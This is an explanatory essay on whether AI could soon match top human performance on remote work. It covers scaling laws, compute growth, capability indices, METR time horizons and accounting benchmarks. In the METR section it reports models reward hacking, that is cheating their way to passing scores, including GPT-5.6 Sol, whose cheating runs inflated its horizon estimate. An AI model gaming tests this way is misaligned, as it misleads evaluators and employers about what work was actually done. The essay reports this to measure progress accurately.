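# Could AI match the best human performance on computer-based work within a few years, and what would follow for jobs, robotics and abundance?

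## What exactly is being predicted?

Computer-based work, also called remote work, is work a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection. Programmers, accountants, translators and contract lawyers do a great deal of it, while roofers and nurses do little. A number of AI developers and forecasters predict that within a few years AI systems will do all such work as well as the best people do, and far more cheaply. Some also expect this cheap digital labour to speed up the design of capable robots and new ways to manufacture things, until most goods cost so little that income hardly limits who can have them, a condition usually called post-scarcity.

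The forecasts differ in strength. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate "most of those tasks" that lawyers, accountants and other office staff do, Futurism reported. Elon Musk's August 2026 prediction, as reported by the Free Press Journal, covers nearly every kind of digital work by the end of 2027 but excludes anything that involves "shaping atoms". As reported, neither man specified which human AI would have to match. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that existing trends could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most knowledge work, if they continued for another one to five years.

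### Some vocabulary

The systems in question are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. ifa, an Australian trade publication for financial advisers, describes it as "essentially a large probability machine". Training sets the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions, then typically trains it further on problems whose answers a person or a program can check. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time somebody gives it work.

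Training and inference both consume compute, the field's word for computing power. A developer pays for training largely once per model, but the cost of inference recurs with each piece of work and so sets a minimum price for machine labour. *AI 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, treats compute for both as a driver of capability, on the grounds that much progress has come from general methods that use more of it.

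An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A program sends the model a request, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or running code. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people.

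### A chain of five claims

The full forecast contains at least five separate claims:

1. AI systems match the best people on computer-based tasks.
2. They do so for a small fraction of what those people cost.
3. Firms hand the work over to them.
4. Capable robots follow, and then atomically precise manufacturing (APM), meaning the making of products in which each atom is in a specified place.
5. Goods become abundant.

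A forecaster who is fairly confident in each of the five claims should be much less confident that all of them hold. If, for illustration, each claim had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 17%.

An AI system that matches the best human performance may not be cheaper than hiring a person. It might equal a leading tax lawyer only by running for hours on expensive hardware, or by producing ten drafts from which a human expert picks the good one.

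Even if a system is cheap, a firm has to connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and, in some trades, satisfy a regulator before using it. Fortune (2026) reported research by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that compared the tasks a language model could in theory handle with those for which people were observed using Claude. For computer and mathematical workers, the shares were 94% and 33% respectively. The researchers rated one task of doctors, authorising drug refills to pharmacies, as fully exposed to AI, but had not yet observed Claude performing it. Both figures are imprecise, because the 94% is a judgement about what models could do and the 33% leaves out the use of rival products. Still, the gap is large enough to be a good reason to distinguish what AI can do from what people use it to do.

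A firm can copy software as soon as it works, but somebody has to build each robot, as Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Their study assumes that capable robots already exist, and even then it remains an open question how many the world could make. AI that does office work could still advance robotics by automating research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* lists robotics and nanotechnology among the fields where automated research could bring large gains. The same article expects digital AI researchers to have a bounded effect at first, even on AI research itself, because experiments need scarce compute. Experiments in robotics and chemistry also need materials and time. APM carries a further risk, since nobody has yet built a general-purpose version of it, and more research labour helps only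 if a workable design exists.

Abundance depends on more than production. Land and energy may stay scarce even when machines are plentiful, and people who lose their salaries may be unable to buy even cheap goods unless they have another source of income.

The predicted steps may also happen out of order. A firm may give routine letters to a system that is much less capable than its best employee, because the system is cheap and the letters are unimportant. Adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI matches top practitioners. Nor does an excellent benchmark score show much about whether firms are adopting AI.

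### The standard of comparison

Best-case human performance can be defined as what a top practitioner delivers on a task with adequate time and tools. This is a higher standard than the work of an average employee who has a deadline and other jobs to do. The lower standard matters most to an employer deciding whether to replace ordinary staff, but the higher one matters more for predictions about robotics and abundance, because the hope that AI will open up new kinds of manufacturing depends on research of a quality that few people can produce.

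A job also involves more than one task. Bouquet (2026) models AI as changing the productivity of particular tasks rather than acting directly on whole occupations, and the effect on an occupation then depends on which tasks are automated. If software removes the easy part of a job, the rest is more demanding, fewer people qualify for it, and wages can rise while employment falls. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, explains that if software removes the hardest part, more people can do what remains, and wages may fall while employment rises. The strongest version of the forecast avoids this complication by positing a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that could take over a remote employee's job without the firm having to redesign it.

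### An accountant's month

Accounting shows how much these standards can differ. AI passed the profession's exams in 2023, when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, averaged 85.1% across four sets of accounting certification exams. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and tests something closer to the job. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped to create ten fictional companies, each set at the end of a month, and wrote 160 tasks typical of an accountant's work at that time: reconciling accounts, posting entries, explaining variances and preparing schedules. The AI agent receives a short request that doesn't list files or explain the method. For each task, an expert wrote a model answer of top industry quality and a marking scheme averaging about 14 yes-or-no criteria.

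Claude-Fable-5, the best of nine models, met 56.4% of the criteria. It produced a fully correct answer at least once in eight attempts on 20.1% of the tasks. No model was fully correct in all eight attempts on more than 2.6% of the tasks. The same system looks useful to an employer who wants partial help, erratic to one who wants an occasional success that a person can recognise, and unusable to one who wants books that nobody needs to check.

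One published task illustrates the difference. It involves reconciling a law firm's December ledger of client cost advances (money the firm lays out for clients and expects to recover) with its general ledger. Muse-Spark-1.1, a model from Meta, found that both showed a balance of zero, confirmed several supporting figures, corrected a labelling slip worth $2,950 and concluded that the general ledger needed no dollar adjustment. The arithmetic was right, and a manager who checked only that the balances agreed would have approved the work. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense instead of as recoverable advances, and the model had never opened the document that authorised their recovery. It missed this error, which the experts had built the task around, and met 11 of the 24 criteria.

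Benchek and colleagues kept tasks from companies on which three earlier models had scored badly, so the scores probably understate how an agent would do over a whole month of work, which includes easier stretches. But the test is lenient in excluding tasks that need a human in the loop. It therefore doesn't measure the skill of knowing when to ask a question, which Benchek and colleagues say staff accountants use constantly. The model answers represent top-quality work, so a system can fall well short of them and still match many working accountants, who might not score 100% either.

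By November 2026, the top score on the benchmark's public page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, had risen 15 points to 71.5%. Mercor, which built the test, had also cut it to 100 tasks and changed the number of runs it averages, so the rise reflects both better models and a changed test. Its summary was still that frontier agents "cannot yet reliably close the books". Mercor also sells training data for AI models, which gives it some commercial interest in pointing out weaknesses that such data might fix.

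Other tests of similar work suggest that stronger agents' remaining errors come mostly from misreading instructions or poor professional judgement. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), in which agents build financial spreadsheets, compares twelve Claude and GPT agents with eight weaker agents from other developers. Among the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of attempts with wrong final calculations failed for those reasons, and only 13% because of faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. In one error of the first kind, some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. The stronger agents made far fewer construction errors, but they did not misread or misjudge less often. If that pattern persists, agents may match an average clerk well before they match a top practitioner, whose value lies largely in judgement.

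The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of standard. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a collection of results from many tests, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, and at 20.0% on ProgramBench, where agents have to rebuild complete programs from scratch. Both tests consist of computer-based work. They do not share a scale, but a reader who saw only the GDPval score would think the first claim much closer to coming true than a reader who saw only the ProgramBench score.

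### How much work is at stake

The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done from home dates from the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used surveys of nearly 1,000 US occupations from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most respondents worked outdoors every day, the average respondent used email less than once a month, or handling objects was very important. They counted the rest as feasible from home. These occupations made up 37% of US jobs and, assuming equal hours, 46% of wages, which implies that they paid about 45% more on average than other jobs. The share is lower in poorer countries, with under a quarter of jobs in Mexico and Turkey compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

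Epoch AI used the same database to study a narrower question, whether each task in each occupation can be done remotely. It had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, label the tasks and manually checked a small random sample. The model labeled about 34% of tasks as remote. But only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three.

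The 34% and the 37% are close, but they measure different things. The real disagreement is between 37% of jobs and 13% of occupations, and it has several sources. Epoch AI suggests that one is a difference in purpose. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know what people could do from home in an emergency, when standards for acceptable service had dropped, whereas Epoch AI wanted to know what an AI agent with control of a computer might soon automate. For example, Dingel and Neiman's method classes 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which made sense while schools were teaching online. Reclassifying them would lower the 37% total by about six percentage points.

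The methods have the same effect. Dingel and Neiman presume that a job can be done at home unless something rules it out, and they call the result an upper bound. Their rules also misclassify some occupations, admitting couriers and childcare workers but excluding tax preparers and travel agents. Epoch AI's stricter count requires every one of five tasks to qualify, so a single site visit or face-to-face meeting is enough to remove an occupation. The units differ as well. The 37% weights each occupation by the number of people in it, while a share of occupations counts them all equally. Bouquet's estimates for a related quantity, exposure to software that uses language models, show how much such choices matter. Exposed tasks account for about 52% of the wage bill but 42% of employment.

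Remote tasks cluster in certain occupations. If they were scattered at random, fewer than 1% of occupations would have five remote tasks out of five, so the 13% that do reflect a real core of almost wholly digital professions. Most remote tasks, however, are in jobs that also involve physical or in-person work. Roughly a third of all tasks are relevant to the claim that AI will match people at computer-based tasks, and Epoch AI estimates that automating them would at least double US GDP. The 13% to 18% of occupations is a better guide to the claim that a drop-in worker could take over whole jobs as they now stand.

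Neither boundary is fixed. During the pandemic, doctors began to see patients by video, possibly with some loss of quality, although this work had seemed to require meeting in person. Employers with access to very cheap digital labour would have a reason to redesign jobs in the same way, and AI systems could then do a larger share of work than present job descriptions suggest.

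## How are scaling curves turned into a date?

Forecasts that AI will soon match people at computer-based work usually start from scaling laws, which are simple formulas for estimating how much a language model's predictions will improve when a developer makes it larger and trains it on more text. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs and then extend them to larger runs. To get a date, forecasters must also estimate how fast training resources are growing and how good a model must be before it can do a job.

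### The formula and its corrections

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known scaling law to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times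 the compute.

A worked example shows how the gains shrink. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives corrected constants for the formula: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens of text has a loss of about 2.17. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss falls to 1.97, and another tenfold increase in both brings it to 1.89. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by only 0.09. The probability that the model typically gives to the actual next token rises from 11% to 14% and then to 15%, and under this formula it cannot exceed about 16%.

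The 2022 law corrected an earlier one, which Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The earlier law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They traced the difference partly to the earlier study's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they could have been. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

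Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a chart and found that the printed formula didn't fit them. Rounding caused much of the mismatch. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the original team averaged the errors instead of adding them. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla actually used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are nearly equal.

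Developers have since moved well beyond 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,875 tokens per parameter. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a small model on more data than the ratio of 20 calls for, since small models are cheaper to run.

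Extrapolation is the more serious problem for forecasting. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the formula to the smaller runs in the 2022 data and tested it on larger ones, leaving a fiftyfold gap in compute between the two groups. The formula had described the full data well, but its predictions for the held-out runs were noticeably worse. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as the standard method's answer. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the predicted dates for reaching that loss differ by one and a half to three years, before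 any attempt to predict the effect on jobs. Some of the spread comes from the standard method's failure to find the best fit, but in an artificial example where both fits were provably within 1% of the best, the factor was still about 75.

### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Better algorithms add to this. If researchers learn to reach the same result with a third of the compute, it is like having three times as many chips. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain.

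Algorithmic gains are harder to estimate than physical compute, because researchers have to compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same result. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues cite a gain of about threefold a year in image recognition over the past decade, and similar or higher rates for language over a shorter period. They also cite an estimate of about sixfold a year from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which draws on many tests. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. To get this figure, they multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to be conservative.

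If physical compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold yearly algorithmic gain brings combined growth to 15 times a year, and a sixfold gain brings it to 30. After four years, the totals are about 50,000 and 810,000 times the starting level, a sixteenfold difference. The dates at which the two rates reach a given level differ much less. The table shows how long a 100,000-fold increase would take under various assumptions.

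| Physical compute, per year | Algorithmic gain, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years to a 100,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | none | 5× | 7.2 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 5.7 |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 4.3 |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 3.4 |

The second row reflects a slowdown that Epoch AI researchers predicted in a 2025 podcast. Part of the fivefold growth had come from longer training runs, but companies that want to release products quickly have little reason to train for more than several months. Without the contribution from longer runs, the researchers estimated growth of 2.5 to 3 times a year. An average that starts in 2020 would be slow to show the slowdown.

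When effective compute grows fast, even a large error in estimating how much a job needs moves the forecast date by only a few years. This helps explain why some forecasters are confident about dates despite such rough inputs. Suppose a job needs 1,000 times more effective compute than a forecaster thought. If effective compute grows 15-fold each year, the error delays the date by about two and a half years. But this depends on growth continuing, which depends on power, chips and data. If effective compute were only doubling each year by then, the same error would delay the date by ten years.

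Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent, and they may not be. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points to some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of compute to develop better algorithms. If so, a slowdown in chips would reduce both rates, and the second row of the table would be too optimistic.

### From GPT-2 to a remote worker

The best-known forecast based on effective compute is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and concluded that a drop-in remote worker was plausible by 2027. His argument has five steps.

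1. **Count the past increase.** Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, he estimated, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude.
2. **Describe what it bought.** He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.
3. **Project the increase forward.** He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the following four years, with a best guess of about 5.
4. **Infer a similar leap in ability.** A second jump of that size would take models from the high-school student to something like an expert.
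5. **Add the missing equipment.** Developers would also remove what he called "hobbling", by giving models tools, time to think and knowledge of the employer's business, and so turn a chatbot into a colleague.

Only the first step is mostly measurement. Researchers at Epoch AI likewise put the growth in physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at roughly 10,000-fold, though outsiders often have to estimate what a company used. The algorithmic part is less certain, for the reasons above. The third step extrapolates a measured trend, which has roughly held. At a growth rate of 15 times a year, effective compute would have grown about 25,000-fold, or 4.4 orders of magnitude, between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026.

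The comparison with schoolchildren is a judgement that is not easy to defend. GPT-4 could pass accounting exams that nearly any high-school student would fail, but it was unreliable at long tasks that a student could finish. If a model does not match any single human age, it is unclear what the next "equal" leap would lead to.

The fourth step also requires equal multiples of compute to produce equal improvements in ability. The scaling law doesn't directly support this, because each multiple lowers the loss by less than the one before. The step could still be right, because large models already predict the easy parts of a text well. The remaining improvements may come from harder parts that depend on reasoning or specialist knowledge, so a small fall in loss might represent a large gain in skill. The scaling law can't confirm or rule out this hypothesis. The fifth step has no measured trend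 behind it either. Aschenbrenner was right that developers would build agents and give models more time to think, but the compute figures don't show how much of an employee's job those changes cover.

### Error on text and success at work

Any argument of this form is weakest where it infers job performance from loss. Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with whether someone does a job well. In the accounting test, the model that failed to correct the law firm's accounts failed because it left one document unopened. A tendency to make such mistakes would barely change an average over billions of tokens, but it determines whether the accounts are right.

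Loss is some guide to ability. Chinchilla, for example, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, over seven percentage points more than Gopher, which was trained with the same compute. *AI in 2030* relies on the more general idea that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. It projects that by 2030 the largest models will use 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025. It also forecasts that AI will by then write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures, because benchmarks for both already showed progress.

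*AI in 2030* does not use the same method to predict when general intelligence will arrive. Existing benchmarks may leave out the parts of human work that are hardest for AI, and scaling had not yet brought much improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without human help, so there was no curve to extend. By 2026, however, Genewein and colleagues could list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, among the results that AI runs had produced. A flat curve is therefore poor evidence that AI will remain unable to do a task, and equally poor evidence for any particular date.

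People who agree about how much compute will grow can also disagree about how AI will change work. In the 2025 podcast, the two researchers from Epoch AI both expected a training run 1,000 times larger by the end of the decade. One said they wouldn't be surprised if people had stopped writing code by then, while the other would have been very surprised. They moved closer once they separated writing code from the rest of an engineer's job, such as deciding what to build, a distinction they hadn't drawn from any scaling curve.

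### An index of capability

Forecasters can extrapolate test results directly instead of relying on loss. A single benchmark is of limited use for this, because models typically go from low scores to near the maximum within one to three years. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests.

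For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI uses the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using any information about compute or release dates. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

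Epoch AI calculates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. A forecaster who had extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have expected a gain of about 13 points by November 2026, while the faster trend gives about 30.

The effect of a 14-point gain depends on the test. Epoch AI compares two equally difficult benchmarks: ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems). Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace, that would take less than a year for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML. Actual scores also vary between tests. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition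 and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematical problems.

The link to paid work is even looser. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and treats only comparisons between models as informative. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, but this observed correlation may not last. The index also contains no human professionals, so no score corresponds to the level of a good accountant, let alone the best one. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None of the models met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

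The index may rise faster than usefulness at work. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate what those models can do. A less deliberate bias may also contribute, because benchmarks favour problems with answers that somebody can mark, and the new training methods of 2024 work best on those problems. Many jobs involve decisions that nobody can mark for months, if ever.

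### What reasoning models changed

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has two inputs, the size of the model and the amount of training text. Reasoning models added two more. One is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which makes successful attempts more likely. The other is compute at run time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and usually does better if it can write more.

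Training compute on its own has become a worse guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI researchers think Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, was essentially Grok 3 with further reinforcement learning, which took less compute than Grok 3's original training. The two models' total training compute therefore differs by less than a factor of two, however much the extra training improved the results.

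A model's score now also depends on how much reasoning it does, so Epoch AI's data list results for GPT-5 mini at a "medium" setting and for the smaller GPT-5 nano at "high". A forecast that AI will manage some task by 2028 is incomplete unless it also specifies how much the user will spend on each attempt.

All this could be seen as another form of scaling. *AI in 2030* argues that many researchers had predicted the need for better use of compute at run time, that reinforcement learning for reasoning began to work once models were large enough, and that using more compute for it brings further gains. On that view, forecasters only have to add new inputs to the old curve. But the paper also concedes that such breakthroughs are hard to predict from existing results, which matters more for estimating dates. The faster trend covers little more than two years and depends heavily on one family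 of methods. The next 30 points on the index will take about two years if that trend continues, but five if progress falls back to the pace of models without reasoning.

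## What does the growing length of tasks AI can complete imply?

To forecast AI's effect on jobs from its test scores, a forecaster needs a scale that applies to both. Researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed using the time a task takes a person. They give an AI system tasks that take people a minute, an hour or a day, and look for the length at which it starts to fail. Their chart is probably the best-known evidence that AI will soon complete long computer-based tasks unaided. It is evidence only about capability, not about cost or adoption.

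### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

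An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, roughly 1,000 runs in all, within limits on time and text. Most of the scoring is automatic. Staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and rescore those runs.

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write it is

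P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. METR plots h against the model's release date on a scale where equal steps upward are equal multiples of time, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

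### From four minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, at around 110 minutes. The table shows how much the figures have changed. Those up to Claude Opus 4.6 are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the ranges in brackets are METR's confidence intervals.

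| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR revised its method twice. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how closely a fitted curve follows the data, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. When METR added Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May, it also warned that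 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The last row comes from a newer and longer set of tasks, which METR introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

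### How long until a month, or a year?

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period measured. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated a doubling time of perhaps four months for 2024. In January 2026, using the larger set of tasks and only the models released since 2024, METR estimated 89 days. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3, a four-month one by 8 and an 89-day one by 17.

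A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a month and 7 to reach a year. The table counts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
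| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

The November result allows a rough check. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, so a one-week model would have arrived around December 2026 on the seven-month trend, or in August or September on the four-month trend. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, which favours the faster trends, but only weakly, because 16 hours was a lower bound and the two results come from different tasks. If the doubling time from Astra onward is 3.6 months, models could complete one-month tasks in about April 2027 and one-year tasks in about May 2028.

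The older figures also show the acceleration. From GPT-4 to o1 the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, a doubling every 6.3 months, and from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 it doubled about every 3.4 months. Lee is cautious about the second rate because the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is so wide. But even at the bottom of that interval, five hours, the doubling time after o1 would have been about 4.8 months.

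Doubling the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easier range, and horizons grew faster after o1 even though further gains were harder, so the apparent speed-up is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the scale.

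### How firm are the estimates?

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left to set an upper limit on its horizon. For Mythos Preview, the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is 2.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. An extrapolation that starts at 16 hours carries that uncertainty in addition to any uncertainty about the trend.

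Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026, it estimated about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half at the four-month rate. Few tasks in the suite are long, so rescoring a handful of them can change the curve a lot, and 270 hours is far longer than the tasks METR used to fit the curve. Counting a cheat as a failure seems right for an employer, who wants the work done, but a run that ended in a cheat doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly.

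The human times are also uncertain. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them all by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

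So the sampling objection weakens any particular horizon estimate more than it weakens the trend. But ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its harder tasks to more able people. If it did, and they finished quickly, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

The contractors have also never seen the project before, whereas an employee knows the code and the people who wrote it. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that extreme, a task that METR counts as a week's work would take half a day for the expert whose job is at stake.

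### Success half the time

Few employers would keep an accountant who got half the month-end closes wrong. Marcus criticizes the response to the Mythos Preview result on similar grounds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, arguing that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI.

The time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, Naam reads the 80% horizon from METR's chart as 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

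METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. The logistic formula gives some idea of the scale. If Opus 4.5's curve kept its shape all the way up, its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. The same calculation for Mythos Preview, using its 50% and 80% horizons of 16 and 4 hours, gives about ten minutes. Both numbers are extrapolations, and a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends, but they show that we can infer little from a 50% horizon about work that nobody intends to check.

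METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a similar rate whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%, and it expects higher success rates to follow the same trend. If so, AI will reach high reliability on tasks of a given length a roughly fixed time after it reaches 50%. If task length doubles every four months, the fourfold gap between Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a delay of eight months. The delay matters less where work is easy to check, as with code that must pass a test, because an agent can try again when it fails.

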